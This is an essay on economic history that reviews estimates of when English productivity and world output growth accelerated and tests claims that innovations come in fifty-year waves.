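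### Out of farming before the factories

Records of people's jobs help date the growth that the revision pushed back before 1760. Harley reports estimates by the Cambridge Group, a centre for population history, that about two thirds of English men worked in farming around 1600 and about a fifth in manufacturing. By the middle of the eighteenth century, the shares were around 40% each, and fewer men were feeding a population some 40% larger.

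Better farming could produce this shift without any new industrial machine, so industrialisation can be a result of growth as well as a cause. More productive farming frees workers for industry. It also creates customers for what they make, because people spend a smaller share of their income on food and more on manufactured goods as they grow richer.

The job figures also changed the estimates for industry. In a later re-examination, Crafts accepted that Britain was considerably more industrial in the mid-eighteenth century than he had assumed in the 1980s. If industry had more workers at the start, each produced less, so output per worker must have grown faster to reach the known later level. Crafts concluded that it grew faster than he had once thought, but more slowly than writers before the 1980s had claimed.

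The Dutch labour force moved out of farming earlier than England's. Wrigley notes that by the 1670s only about 40% of it worked in agriculture, and that Adam Smith saw Britain as following a path the Dutch had already taken. The Dutch economy then stagnated in the eighteenth century, so a large movement out of farming did not guarantee continued growth.

### Reading productivity from wages and population

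In *When Did Growth Begin?*, Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025) estimated English productivity from 1250 to 1870, mainly from the real wages of unskilled building workers and the size of the population, which are among the best-measured series for so long a period. They treated early England as a Malthusian economy, in which population growth lowers wages. Because land is fixed, each additional worker adds less output, and employers pay less.

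In its simplest form, their equation for the wage that employers will pay is

w = φ + a − αl

where w is the real wage, a is productivity and l is the number of workers, all in logarithms. The constant φ takes in the fixed supply of land. The number α measures how strongly a larger workforce depresses wages. If productivity stays the same, wages and population move in opposite directions along a fixed line. If productivity rises, the line shifts upwards, and employers can pay the same number of workers more.

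For three centuries, English wages rose when the population fell and fell when it grew. Between 1300 and 1450, plague and other disasters halved the population, and wages rose substantially. Between 1450 and 1600, the population recovered and wages fell. By 1630, both were almost exactly where they had been in 1300, which could hardly have happened if productivity had grown in between. During the seventeenth century, wages began to drift above their earlier level for a given population.

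Calculating the drift requires α, which is hard to estimate because wages also affect population. Better-paid people may marry earlier and lose fewer children. Bouscasse and colleagues needed a change in population that wages had not caused, so they used the Black Death of 1348. They compared the 1340s with the 1360s, skipping the 1350s because a statute of 1351 was meant to hold wages at their old level. Dividing the rise in log wages by the fall in log population gave α = 0.70. A second method, which models births and deaths over the whole period, gave similar results.

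Suppose the population doubles and wages stay the same. On the old line, wages would have dropped by a factor of 2^α, so productivity must have risen by that factor. With α at 0.70, the factor is 2^0.70, or about 1.62, so productivity has grown by 62%.

Bouscasse and colleagues then allowed for two structural breaks in the growth rate. They fixed one in 1810, to represent the Industrial Revolution, and estimated the other from the data, considering any date between 1550 and 1800. The most likely date was 1600, but it is rather uncertain. The simple model gives a 59% probability that the break came before 1640, shortly before the English Civil War, and 73% that it came before 1680.

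The growth rates depend heavily on what else the model includes:

| Version of the model | Before 1600 | 1600 to 1800 | From 1810 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and labour only | 0% a decade | 4% | 19% |
| With capital | 0% | 3% | 16% |
| With capital, and land mattering less after 1760 | 0% | 2% | 5% |

Bouscasse and colleagues prefer the last version. Its 95% ranges are 1% to 4% for the middle period and 3% to 8% for the final period, so the size of the second acceleration is uncertain too. Other wage series and another source for the medieval population gave broadly similar results. When they allowed for changes in the number of days people worked each year, the rates rose slightly, to 3% and 6%.

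At the preferred rates, growth of 2% per decade compounds to a rise of about 49% between 1600 and 1800 (1.02^20), and growth of 5% per decade compounds to about 28% between 1810 and 1860 (1.05^5). Together they give a rise of about 90%. Bouscasse and colleagues' own total is 95% between 1500 and 1850. Rounding and the omission of the decade after 1800 could account for the small difference, since a rate that rounds to 2% could produce anything from 35% to 64% over two centuries.

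More of the total rise came in the two slow centuries than in the fast half-century that followed. These rates are roughly in line with the other estimates. Averaged over 1801 to 1860, Crafts and Harley's annual rates in the first table equal about 6% a decade, and Antràs and Voth's preferred rates equal about 4%.

### Coal in place of land

The fall from 16% to 5% in the last column of the table deserves more attention than the date of 1600. The fall results from a decision about how to treat land. Before the nineteenth century, land limited nearly everything people made. Wrigley calls such economies organic, because almost all their materials came from plants and animals. Most of their energy did too, as food for workers, fodder for horses and wood for fires. Producing more of any of these required more land, or better use of it.

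Coal needed hardly any land. By Wrigley's estimates, which Bouscasse and colleagues reproduce, working animals, people and firewood supplied 88% of the energy used in England and Wales in 1560. In 1850 they supplied less than 7%, and coal supplied 92%. Total energy use grew more than tenfold between 1700 and 1850, almost entirely from coal. Wrigley finds it ironic that Thomas Malthus published his theory of population in England in 1798, just as it was ceasing to apply there.

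If land matters less, a growing population depresses wages less. Bouscasse and colleagues therefore let the importance of land change after 1760, and used rents to estimate how fast. The amount of labour and capital grew enormously after 1760 while rents rose only modestly, which suggests that farmers and manufacturers were managing with relatively little additional land. Once the model includes capital, the exponent on land is 0.54 before 1760, and it falls to 0.29 by 1860. In the earlier example, if the population doubles and wages hold steady, an exponent of 0.54 implies that productivity rose by 45%, but a constant exponent of 0.29 implies only 22%. The same wages and population thus yield much less productivity growth. (Rapid population growth also helps the model to explain Engels' Pause, the decades in which output per worker rose and real wages hardly did.)

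The model counts coal's contribution as part of the declining importance of land instead of as productivity, without reducing that contribution. Bouscasse and colleagues accept that one could count the whole change as productivity, as the version with 16% a decade does, and say that the choice depends on how detailed a model one wants. So a gradualist who cites 5% a decade as evidence that little happened after 1810 is using a definition of productivity that excludes the steam engine.

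Their calculation of long-run wages shows how much the declining importance of land mattered. With land as important as it was before 1760, productivity growth of 6% a decade would eventually raise wages fourfold, at which point population growth would cancel any further gain. With land as unimportant as it was by 1860, the same productivity growth would raise wages eighteenfold. This is good evidence for the rupture reading, and better than the growth rates, because it concerns how the economy worked and not only how fast it grew.

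The shift to coal also began before 1760, but Bouscasse and colleagues hold land's importance constant until then. In Wrigley's figures, coal already provided half of all energy in 1700, twelve times as much as in 1560. People burned it for heat, in place of wood, and hardly anyone had yet thought of using it to drive a machine. If land's importance was falling from 1600, some of the 2% a decade that Bouscasse and colleagues call productivity growth was probably an early stage of coal replacing land.

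### Why Gregory Clark's series looks different

Gregory Clark, who compiled many of the wage and rent records used throughout this debate, estimated English productivity back to 1209 and got a very different result. In his series, productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth. If his figures are right, the productivity gains of the Industrial Revolution did little more than reverse an earlier decline.

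Clark used much the same method as Antràs and Voth, averaging real wages, rents and returns on capital. Bouscasse and colleagues traced the disagreement to several sources. An error in Clark's 2010 series, which he corrected in 2016, produced a false drop of about 22% between the 1540s and the 1550s. He also weighted each change by the shares of land, labour and capital at the start of the period, while Bouscasse and colleagues averaged the shares at the start and the end, a choice that matters a good deal before 1600.

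The remaining differences come from thin evidence. Medieval rents are hard to interpret because feudal tenants owed their lords much besides money. Between 1250 and 1500, rents fall by 32% in Clark's 2010 series and rise by 45% in his 2016 series. To calculate labour's share of income, he assumed that in every century 34% of the population worked and each worker worked 300 days a year. Other historians think the number of working days fell sharply after the Black Death and rose again later.

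When Bouscasse and colleagues applied Clark's method to their own rents, wages and shares, they got almost exactly their own productivity series, so the disagreement comes from the data rather than the method. But their rents before 1760 come from their model, not from records, and this test can't show that their rents are more accurate than Clark's. Outside evidence is more helpful. Robert Allen estimated that productivity in farming alone was 162% higher in 1850 than in 1500, which is hard to reconcile with no growth at all. Clark himself wrote that the swings in his series implied "quite inexplicable fluctuations" in the early economy unless they were measurement error.

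### Two changes of pace, and what lay behind them

Bouscasse and colleagues' results support two accelerations in England, one around 1600 and another around 1810. The evidence for the first is stronger in one respect, because they searched for its date but chose 1810 themselves. Their model also represents any acceleration as a sudden step. A gradual rise in growth over three centuries would still have appeared as two steps, so the results can't rule out gradualism.

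Other methods give other dates. Crafts and Mills (2016), in *Six Centuries of British Economic Growth*, found no trend growth in output per person before the 1660s, then two accelerations, one before the Industrial Revolution and one after it. The dates of 1600 and the 1660s may be compatible. England's population grew until about 1650, then stopped growing for a century. In a country short of land, rising productivity before 1650 could have supported more people without raising income per person until population growth stopped.

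The early date counts against Douglass North and Barry Weingast's argument that the Glorious Revolution of 1688 laid the foundation for growth by making property secure. In the simplest version of Bouscasse and colleagues' model, productivity rose by 34% between 1600 and 1680 and grew only slightly faster afterwards. The settlement of 1688 therefore probably did not start growth, though it may have helped to sustain it.

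It is much harder to say which of the earlier changes did start it. Productivity in this model is whatever moves wages after allowing for population, capital and land. It includes better tools, but also foreign trade, colonial exploitation and the sale of the monasteries' land under Henry VIII. Even a labour market that slowly became freer would look like rising productivity, because employers would be paying workers closer to what they produced. Nobody can tell from this series whether techniques or institutions changed in kind in 1600, or whether people did more of what they already knew how to do.

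England's growth in the seventeenth century need not have been unique. Bouscasse and colleagues calculate that productivity growth of 3% a decade could eventually double wages even in an economy tied to the land, and that wages would take centuries to fall back once it stopped. They think this could explain what the historian Jack Goldstone calls efflorescences, long spells of prosperity such as those of ancient Rome, Song China and the Dutch golden age. England in 1700, with productivity growing at about 2% a decade, might have been in the middle of another. But England's growth then sped up, unlike that of the others, and its economy was ceasing to depend on land.

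## World output over thousands of years: one jump, several jumps or one accelerating curve

English records begin in the thirteenth century, too late to show whether anything like industrial growth had happened before, for instance when people took up farming. A few economists therefore use estimates of world output that go back ten thousand years or more. Most of these are in effect estimates of population. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, Roodman (2020) puts world output in 10,000 BC at $1.6 billion in 1990 prices, which is 4 million people multiplied by $400 a year, a standard figure for bare subsistence. Output and population rose roughly together until about 1800 because most people lived close to subsistence.

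Economists agree that growth has been much faster in the last two centuries than in ancient times, but not on how it sped up. They have fitted three different shapes to much the same numbers.

### One jump, or several

The simplest shape is a single jump from stagnation to growth. It agrees with the Malthusian theory that, before industry, better techniques eventually increased the population rather than income per person. *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch* (Ashraf and Galor, 2011) set out to test that theory. In *As Cosma Shalizi Says, "The Singularity Is in Our Past"* (2013), the economic historian Brad DeLong puts the one great rupture in the long nineteenth century and doubts that people will see such a profound change happen so quickly again. A single jump describes income per person better than it describes total output, which cannot have stagnated if the population grew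 some fortyfold between 10,000 BC and AD 1.

The economist Robin Hanson fitted several jumps. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, took DeLong's own estimates of world output, replaced the earliest figures with newer ones, and treated history as a series of phases. In each phase output doubles at a regular interval. A faster kind of growth starts in a small part of the economy and eventually outgrows the rest. His preferred version gives these results:

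| Phase | Doubling time | When it became the largest part of the economy |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The last date was still in the future when Hanson wrote. World output was then doubling about every 15 years, and in this version the world was still in the middle of a long, slow transition to industry. He also tried adding four exponential curves together, which fitted almost as well. But that version needs two phases after farming, one that doubled every 58 years and became the largest in 1730, and another that doubled every 15 years and became the largest in 1903. Hanson had trouble saying what the extra phase was. His two versions agree to within about 150 years on when farming took over, but their dates for the industrial boundary span almost three centuries.

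### A curve that speeds up with size

The third shape has no separate phases. If Y is world output or population and t is time, then

dY/dt = aY^(1+b)

Dividing both sides by Y gives the growth rate, aY^b. The number a sets the general pace, and b measures how strongly size affects growth.

If b = 0, the growth rate is always a. This is ordinary exponential growth, in which every doubling takes equally long. If b = 1, the growth rate is proportional to output. Output then takes 1/(2aY) years to grow from Y to 2Y and 1/(4aY) years to grow from 2Y to 4Y, so each doubling takes half as long as the last. If the first takes 1,000 years, the next takes 500 and the one after that 250. The times of all the doublings add up to 2,000 years, at which point the curve reaches infinity.

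Any value of b above zero has the same consequence, but it takes longer to occur when b is smaller. Roodman estimated b at about 0.55 for world output since 10,000 BC, so each doubling of output takes about 68% as long as the one before.

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, supplied an economic reason for such a curve:

1. An invention costs the same to make however many people use it.
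2. Each person has the same small chance of inventing something, so technology improves twice as fast in a world with twice as many people.
3. In a Malthusian economy, better technology soon leads to more people instead of higher incomes, so population grows in step with technology.
4. Population therefore grows at a rate proportional to its size, which is the case b = 1.

Step 2 assumes that every invention improves technology by the same percentage. If each one adds a fixed amount instead, b drops to roughly two thirds, and growth still accelerates.

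The cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues had already fitted a curve of this type to world population in 1960. They calculated, presumably as a joke, that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. Roodman's central estimate for infinite output is 2047, which he takes as a sign that the equation stops being accurate before then. The equation assumes, for example, that inventions spread instantly, and it leaves out natural resources. When he added a stock of resources that growth uses up, simulated output rose rapidly and then collapsed. Kremer expected the acceleration to end without a collapse, because people have fewer children once they are rich enough.

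### Where the boundaries would fall

If world output made a single jump, history has one boundary, as the rupture reading requires. Hanson's phases imply two, at the start of farming and of industry, much like Gellner's two great transformations. If output followed one accelerating curve, the Industrial Revolution is not a boundary, because the same equation describes growth in 5000 BC and in 1850. When Roodman plotted output on suitably rescaled axes, the agricultural and industrial revolutions appeared as small deviations from a straight line.

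Any curve of this type seems to bend sharply on an ordinary graph, as world output does near 1800. With b = 1, a graph that stops in 1500 has the same shape as one that stops in 1900, with different numbers on both axes. A scholar in 1500 could therefore have drawn the same bend and placed it in the recent past. Gradualists can accept the curve, even though it ends in very rapid growth, because the rule of growth never changes.

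### Checking the curve against Kremer's own table

Kremer compared estimates of the world's population with its growth rate over a million years. In his simplest regression, the annual growth rate rises by about 0.52 percentage points for each additional billion people, and population accounts for 92% of the variation in growth rates.

| Period | Population at the start | Estimated growth per year | Growth implied by 0.52% per billion |
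|---|---|---|---|
| 4000–3000 BC | 7 million | 0.07% | 0.004% |
| AD 600–1000 | 200 million | 0.07% | 0.10% |
| 1500–1600 | 425 million | 0.25% | 0.22% |
| 1700–1750 | 610 million | 0.33% | 0.32% |
| 1800–1850 | 900 million | 0.58% | 0.47% |
| 1900–1920 | 1.6 billion | 0.83% | 0.85% |
| 1960–1970 | 3.0 billion | 2.0% | 1.6% |
| 1980–1990 | 4.5 billion | 1.8% | 2.3% |

The rule fits growth from 1500 to the 1960s very well. Growth rose over several centuries in that period, which is also evidence against a single sudden jump. The rule fits badly before 1500. Population was almost thirty times as large in AD 600 as in 4000 BC, yet it grew no faster. Even Roodman's smaller exponent implies that the growth rate should have risen about sixfold between those dates. A steady rate of 0.07% a year doubles a population in roughly a thousand years, which is close to the doubling time in Hanson's farming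 phase. The high overall score of 92% hides the poor early fit because early growth rates were all tiny, so errors in them hardly affect the score. Kremer found signs of a break around 200 BC in one version of his test, and suggested that people had been settling new land.

He also looked for a break in 1800. He found none using all his data, but could find one when he left out the years after 1960, when growth had begun to flatten. In a more demanding check, Roodman fitted his curve only to the data up to 1700, added random shocks, and simulated many possible paths from 1700 to 1820. Actual output in 1820 was around the 95th percentile of the simulations. He repeated the exercise for 1870 and 1913, each time including all the earlier data, and actual output was above the 90th percentile both times. Three such results in a row are unlikely to be due to chance, and Roodman accepts that nineteenth-century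 growth broke with the past. The research group AI Impacts, in *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020), reports that the Industrial Revolution falls almost exactly on trend in a plot of doubling times against output, but calls its analysis very crude. A plot that spans so many orders of magnitude can easily hide a doubling of the growth rate.

Hanson reported an average error of 1.7% for his preferred phases and 10% for the best accelerating curve. That comparison favors the phases, because each version of his phase model has eight adjustable numbers and the simple curve has two or three. His other test, which used only data up to 1900, is better. The four-exponential version forecast that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold growth. The version he prefers forecast only 22-fold growth.

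### How much of the early data is guesswork

Most of these numbers come from a popular reference book, Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978). The economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined how they arrived at their figures in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021), and concluded that those before 1500 are little more than guesses for most countries. For Burma, McEvedy and Jones cited a count of houses in 1783 and colonial censuses from 1871, yet gave population figures back to 400 BC. They set Afghanistan's population at half of Iran's for every date before 1900. They estimated that England gained 750,000 people in each half of the seventeenth century, although later work on parish registers shows that its population stopped growing around 1650.

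Other series don't provide much of a check. Angus Maddison, whose estimates of world output are widely used, copied many of the same population figures for the years before 1500. McEvedy and Jones also compared their totals with those of earlier authors as they worked, so their agreement with those authors is largely deliberate.

They defended a low estimate of world population in AD 1, 170 million, partly because it "fits better on the sort of exponentially rising curve" that they thought everyone accepted. Other scholars' estimates run to 300 million or more. With 170 million, population doubled about every 1,850 years between 10,000 BC and AD 1, and about every 1,130 years between AD 1 and 1500, so growth accelerated. If the true figure was half as large again, 255 million, the doubling times become about 1,670 and 2,030 years, so growth slowed.

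Kremer argued that errors in the data would, if anything, hide the pattern he was looking for, faster growth in larger populations. If a population figure is too low, growth after that date looks too fast, so small populations seem to grow quickly. This holds when errors are independent of one another, but errors that come from assuming a smooth curve, or from copying one country's history onto another's, are not independent.

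Ben Garfinkel made the fullest case against the accelerating curve in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He traced Kremer's figures for 10,000–400 BC to a single speculative paragraph in an older book. In other sources, including archaeological series based on radiocarbon dates, he found almost no evidence that growth accelerated steadily before industrialization. He thinks a one-off transition around the Industrial Revolution explains the data at least as well, and that Kremer's model exaggerates how much of early growth came from invention.

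Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested whether b equals 1, when the important question is whether it is above 0, since any positive value produces accelerating growth. Roodman granted that growth may have sped up in separate episodes, and said that the radiocarbon evidence for regional bursts was his favourite part of the paper. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too noisy to use, but pointed out that discarding them doesn't favour separate phases either. The figures after 1500 are the best available, and they show growth rising over centuries. Three successive periods of exponential growth, each at a constant rate, fit that pattern poorly.

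Bad data therefore weakens all three fits before 1500. If nobody knows how fast population grew between AD 1 and 1500, nobody can show whether growth was steady or accelerated in those centuries. In *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson, too, calls the evidence on foragers and early farmers pretty poor.

### Islands cut off by the sea

One piece of Kremer's evidence needs only rough figures. At the end of the last ice age, rising seas separated the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and tiny Flinders Island. If larger populations invent more, the larger regions should have been more technologically advanced by 1500, and they were, in exact order of size. Tasmanians had lost the ability to make bone tools, and the people of Flinders Island had died out. Kremer put the odds of this order arising by chance at 1 in 120.

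This is decent support for the idea that more people produce more inventions, but larger land masses also had more plants and animals worth domesticating, which could have produced the same order. The model is less accurate on quantities. When Kremer adjusted it to match the Old World in 1500, it predicted 0.056 people per square kilometre in the Americas, compared with an estimate of 0.36. Even if he is right about population and invention, something else could have raised the rate of invention in the eighteenth century.

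### The slowdown since the 1960s

Annual growth in world population peaked at 2.1% in 1968 and had fallen by half by 2020. If the growth rate were proportional to population, at 0.52% for every billion people, it would have been about 4% by then. Output growth has slowed less, but Roodman found that since 1990 output has also grown more slowly than his curve predicts.

The most likely explanation is that step 3 of Kremer's argument no longer holds. Richer people used to have more surviving children, who produced more ideas, which made the world richer still, but now richer people have fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses this change to reconcile ten thousand years of accelerating world output with 150 years of steady growth in income per person in the leading economies. Kremer had included the change in the fuller version of his model,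 so the slowdown doesn't refute his account of earlier centuries. It does mean that the history again has a boundary between periods, at the point when families get smaller, a century or more after the first cotton mills.

### Bursts that faded

World totals spaced a century or more apart can hide much regional growth. Jack Goldstone, in *Efflorescences and Economic Growth in World History* (2002), collected cases in which population, trade and output rose sharply for several generations, usually while a state was expanding and building new institutions. In Song China, between the tenth and thirteenth centuries, farmers adopted fast-ripening rice from what is now Vietnam, the government issued paper money, and northern ironworks burned coal. Robert Hartwell's disputed estimate puts iron output in 1078 at about 125,000 tons, roughly what Britain made in the 1790s. Invaders from Manchuria took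 the north in 1127, and the Mongols later took the rest. The Dutch Republic grew rich after about 1580 on shipping, peat fuel and wind-driven sawmills, then stagnated without any comparable disaster.

If such bursts were fairly common, Britain's may have been special only because it lasted. Historians looking for its unique cause might then find convincing reasons for something that was partly luck. Roodman's simulations show that chance can, in principle, determine when growth takes off. He simulated twenty histories from the same starting point under the same rules, and one took off by 3000 BC while others had not done so by AD 5000.

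Goldstone thought that eighteenth-century Britain was at first another efflorescence, and that steam engines and an unusual culture of experimental engineering kept it from fading. The energy figures partly support him. Song ironmasters burned coal and Dutch brewers burned peat, but both used the fuel for heat and still relied on muscle, wind and water to move things. British engines turned heat into motion, which removed a limit on every earlier burst of growth. It is harder to show that growth would have stopped without the engines, because Britain is the only independent case. Belgium, Germany and Japan industrialised later, when they had British machines to copy.

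## Counting inventions and patents: do technological revolutions come in waves?

Estimates of output can show when growth sped up, but not what people invented. Economists who think technological revolutions recur have therefore tried to date the inventions themselves. If major inventions came in bunches about half a century apart, the cotton mill and the steam engine would belong to the first of several similar episodes.

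### Fifty-year cycles in prices, then in inventions

The Russian economist Nikolai Kondratiev argued in 1925 that capitalist economies rise and fall in long waves. He removed the long-term trend from data on prices, interest rates and output, and found the waves in what was left. His theory implied that capitalism would keep recovering, whereas Marxists expected a final crisis. Stalin's government imprisoned him in 1930 and had him shot in 1938.

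Removing the trend is hard because, as Silverberg (2003) explains in *Long Waves*, nobody knows what shape it should have, and a researcher who fits a flexible enough curve can produce almost any long cycle in what remains. Economists can also measure how much of the variation in a series comes from cycles of each length, though they need at least 100 to 200 years of annual figures to detect a 50-year cycle this way. They have mostly found fluctuations of every length, with no convincing peak near 50 years.

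Joseph Schumpeter, an Austrian economist at Harvard, proposed a cause for the waves in *Business Cycles* (1939):

1. Few people have the ability to bring a radically new product or method into use.
2. Once one of them succeeds, a swarm of imitators follows, and credit and prices rise.
3. The swarm upsets prices and costs so much that nobody can plan, so innovation slackens until the economy has adjusted.
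4. Bigger innovations take longer to absorb. Railways or electricity can therefore drive a cycle of about fifty years.

Joseph Schumpeter counted three long waves: one of cotton, iron and steam from 1787 to 1842, one of railways from 1842 to 1897, and one of electricity and the car after 1897. He also claimed that every long wave contained exactly six cycles of eight or nine years, and that each of these contained exactly three shorter cycles of about forty months.

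In his review, *Schumpeter's Business Cycles*, the economist Simon Kuznets (1940) questioned Schumpeter's theory by asking why a gifted entrepreneur should stop while imitators caught up, when he could start on another industry. The theory seemed to require such people to disappear at intervals. Kuznets found it plausible that inventions themselves came in bunches only for the very largest, such as steam power.

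He also pointed out that Kondratiev's evidence came mainly from prices, interest rates and trade measured in current prices. These series peaked around the Napoleonic Wars, the American Civil War and the First World War. Big wars about fifty years apart would produce a long wave in prices even if inventors worked at a steady rate. Nobody had shown such waves in employment or in the quantity of goods produced.

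Schumpeter's dates were also a problem. Companies were running steam railways before the railway wave began, and Schumpeter gave no rule for how much building was enough to start a wave. American railway mileage grew fastest in percentage terms before 1842, but the largest yearly additions came long after 1860. Schumpeter thought charts of pig iron consumption in three countries showed all his cycles very well. Kuznets saw no long wave in the same charts for Britain or Germany, and saw two in the United States where Schumpeter's theory required one.

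### Perez's five revolutions

Carlota Perez avoids some of these objections by giving up the claim that output rises and falls in long waves. She follows the technologies instead, and calls their spread through an economy a "great surge of development". Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, require three things of a technological revolution:

- an input, such as a material or a source of energy, that is cheap, getting cheaper and useful almost everywhere
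- a new infrastructure that widens markets and makes transport or communication cheaper
- a group of related innovations in products and production methods.

Together these change what engineers, managers and investors consider common sense. A single general-purpose technology, such as the steam engine, is only one part of a revolution. Perez dates each revolution from an event that made the new possibilities visible, such as the opening of Arkwright's mill at Cromford in 1771 or the launch of Intel's first microprocessor in 1971.

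| Start | Revolution | Infrastructure | Bubble | Crash and turning point | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1771 | Industrial Revolution | Canals, turnpike roads | Canal mania | 1797–1801 | "Great British leap" |
| 1829 | Steam and railways | Railways, telegraph | Railway mania | 1848–50 | Victorian boom |
| 1875 | Steel, electricity and heavy engineering | Steamships, worldwide railways and telegraph | Foreign investment boom, partly in Argentina and Australia | 1890–95 | Belle Époque, Progressive Era |
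| 1908 | Oil, cars and mass production | Roads, airports, electricity networks | Roaring Twenties | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the US | Post-war boom |
| 1971 | Information and telecommunications | Digital networks, internet | Internet boom, then housing and finance | 2000–03, and from 2008 | Still to come in 2022 |

Perez describes how a surge unfolds in *Second Machine Age or Fifth Technological Revolution?* (2017), an essay on her site The Social Shaping of Technological Revolutions. During the installation period, which lasts 20 to 30 years or more, financiers fund competing experiments with the new technologies. The new industries are too small to absorb all the money, so a bubble forms and bursts. A turning point follows, lasting two to thirteen years or more, during which governments usually regulate finance and reverse some of the inequality the bubble produced. In the deployment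 period, which takes another two decades or so, firms throughout the economy adopt the new methods and many more people benefit.

The intervals between her starting dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. They average 50, but no one could have confidently predicted the fourth from the first three. The third and fourth surges also overlap by more than a decade.

The boundaries also depend partly on which event a scholar treats as the start of a revolution. The economist Andrew Tylecote, who drew on Perez's early work, began his revolutions in 1780, 1850, 1896 and 1945. The last three dates fall almost exactly where Perez's deployment periods begin, halfway through her surges. Tylecote started each period when the economy picked up, while Perez starts it when the technology first appears, and both choices are reasonable.

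Perez's scheme is hard to disprove, because deployment arrives only if governments adopt suitable policies, and the turning point has no maximum length. In 2022 Perez and Murray Leach thought that the world was still in a turning point that had begun by 2008. If the golden age never comes, a defender of the scheme can blame politics. Perez and Murray Leach themselves say that nobody can judge such frameworks correct or incorrect, because each answers its own question. They had also hoped to pool the data behind the rival schemes, but found the figures too scarce and too contested.

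The bubbles did happen, and the railway mania of the 1840s strikingly resembles the internet boom of the 1990s. But the severe financial crashes of 1825 in Britain and 1873 in the United States do not end any installation period in the table. A fair test would need a rule, set in advance, for which crashes count.

Inequality raises a similar problem. The richest 1% of Americans received close to a quarter of all income in the 1920s and again in the 2000s, but much less in between. The French economist Thomas Piketty sees the more equal post-war decades as an exception, whereas Perez and Murray Leach see them as the normal sequel to an installation period. The income series covers little more than one surge, which is too little to show which view is right.

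### How chance produces bunches

Schumpeter's clusters are easier to test than Perez's phases because historians can count inventions by year. But they have to compare those counts with what chance would produce, since even inventions that arrive at random will cluster in some years.

Suppose that major inventions appear at an average rate of m a year, each independently of the others. Statisticians call this a Poisson process. The chance of exactly k inventions in a given year is

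P(k) = e^(−m) × m^k / k!

If inventions occur at random and average one a year, the chance of a year without any is e^(−1), or 37%. The chance of three such years in a row is 0.37 cubed, or 5%. About 8% of years have three inventions or more. Over two centuries, chance alone would produce about six separate gaps of at least three years and about sixteen years with three or more inventions. A historian could easily find a depression to explain each gap and a war or a new bank to explain each cluster, even though they were all random.

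In a Poisson process with a constant rate, the variance of the yearly counts equals their mean. If the variance is larger, the counts are overdispersed, which means that very high and very low counts are both more common than they would be at a constant rate. For example, if the rate is 0.5 in half of the years and 1.5 in the other half, the mean is 1 but the variance is 1.25.

This is evidence that the rate changed, but not that it changed in a cycle. The variance doesn't depend on the order of the years, so it would be 1.25 whether the good years came in a block every half-century or were scattered at random. A steady rise in the rate also produces overdispersion, so anyone looking for waves has to allow for the trend first.

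### Who decides which innovations are basic

Someone also has to decide which inventions to count. The German economist Gerhard Mensch drew up a well-known list in 1975 and concluded that "basic" innovations, those that create new industries, cluster in depressions such as those of the 1880s and 1930s. He reasoned that firms take such risks only when their old products are no longer profitable. Critics soon pointed out that he had relied on a 1958 book of case studies that were not chosen as a representative sample. The book also dealt more with invention than with first commercial use, which Mensch wanted to date.

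Kleinknecht's *Are there Schumpeterian Waves of Innovations?* (1987) compared Mensch's 133 cases with two later lists, of 158 and 170. Together the three lists name 311 different innovations, so at least 161, more than half, appear on only one list. The compilers of the later lists had seen Mensch's, so some of the agreement may be copying. They also dated the same innovation differently. For example, one might choose the first commercially successful steamship and another the first to cross the Atlantic.

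Kleinknecht nevertheless defended the waves. He pooled the lists and counted an innovation once for each list it was on, so that the ones everybody accepted weighed most. Then he took periods of strong and weak economic growth from his earlier work, moved them back twelve years to allow for a delay, and compared the average number of innovations in each. On the list by Heinz-Dieter Haustein and Erich Neuwirth, which he also tested separately, the averages were:

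| Period | Expected innovation | Basic innovations per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1861–1881 | Weak | 0.86 |
| 1881–1901 | Strong | 1.76 |
| 1901–1927 | Weak | 0.81 |
| 1927–1962 | Strong | 1.44 |

These differences are statistically significant by his test. A separate collection of British breakthrough patents showed a similar, weaker pattern for new products, but not for new processes. He found very poor evidence of waves before the mid-nineteenth century, which leaves Schumpeter's first wave without support. He also accepted that two waves are too few to prove statistically that waves recur regularly.

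Silverberg objects that Kleinknecht's test suits quantities that follow a bell curve, not small yearly counts, and that periods drawn around past booms may simply pick out lucky and unlucky stretches. The weighting in the pooled list also creates overdispersion, since counting every innovation three times triples the mean but raises the variance ninefold. Kleinknecht's separate results for each list are safer on this point. Nearly twenty years later, Kleinknecht and van der Panne were still arguing for Schumpeter's clusters in *Who was right?* (2006).

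### Tests that allow for chance

Silverberg and Verspagen (2003), in *Breaking the waves*, combined two of the lists, counted each innovation once and used the earliest date given. They compared the counts with a Poisson process whose rate could rise along a curved trend. The counts were still overdispersed, so innovations bunched more than a smooth trend would predict. But they found no regular interval between bunches and no sign that one busy spell led to another. The results supported only the weakest version of the clustering hypothesis. They concluded that proponents of innovation-driven long waves "have stretched the statistical evidence too far".

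Two years later, de Groot and Franses (2005), in *Cycles in basic innovations*, reported five cycles in the same series, which runs from 1764 to 1976 and has between zero and eight innovations a year. They tried 66 possible cycle lengths one at a time, then put the five that fit best into a single model with a rising trend. For each cycle they calculated a p-value, the probability of a fit at least that good if no such cycle existed.

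| Cycle length | p-value |
|---|---|
| 5 years | 0.008 |
| 13 years | 0.112 |
| 24 years | 0.005 |
| 34 years | 0.341 |
| 61 years | 0.0001 |

Two of the five, the 13-year and 34-year cycles, miss the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The others look stronger than they are, because trying 66 cycle lengths and keeping the best will produce some good fits by luck. A crude correction is to multiply each p-value by 66. Only the 61-year cycle then passes, with a corrected p-value of about 0.007.

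Even the 61-year cycle is doubtful. The series covers only three and a half such cycles. The model also assumes that, apart from the cycles, innovations grew at a constant percentage rate, whereas Silverberg and Verspagen had found that a curved trend fitted better. The apparent cycle may therefore partly reflect a bend in the trend.

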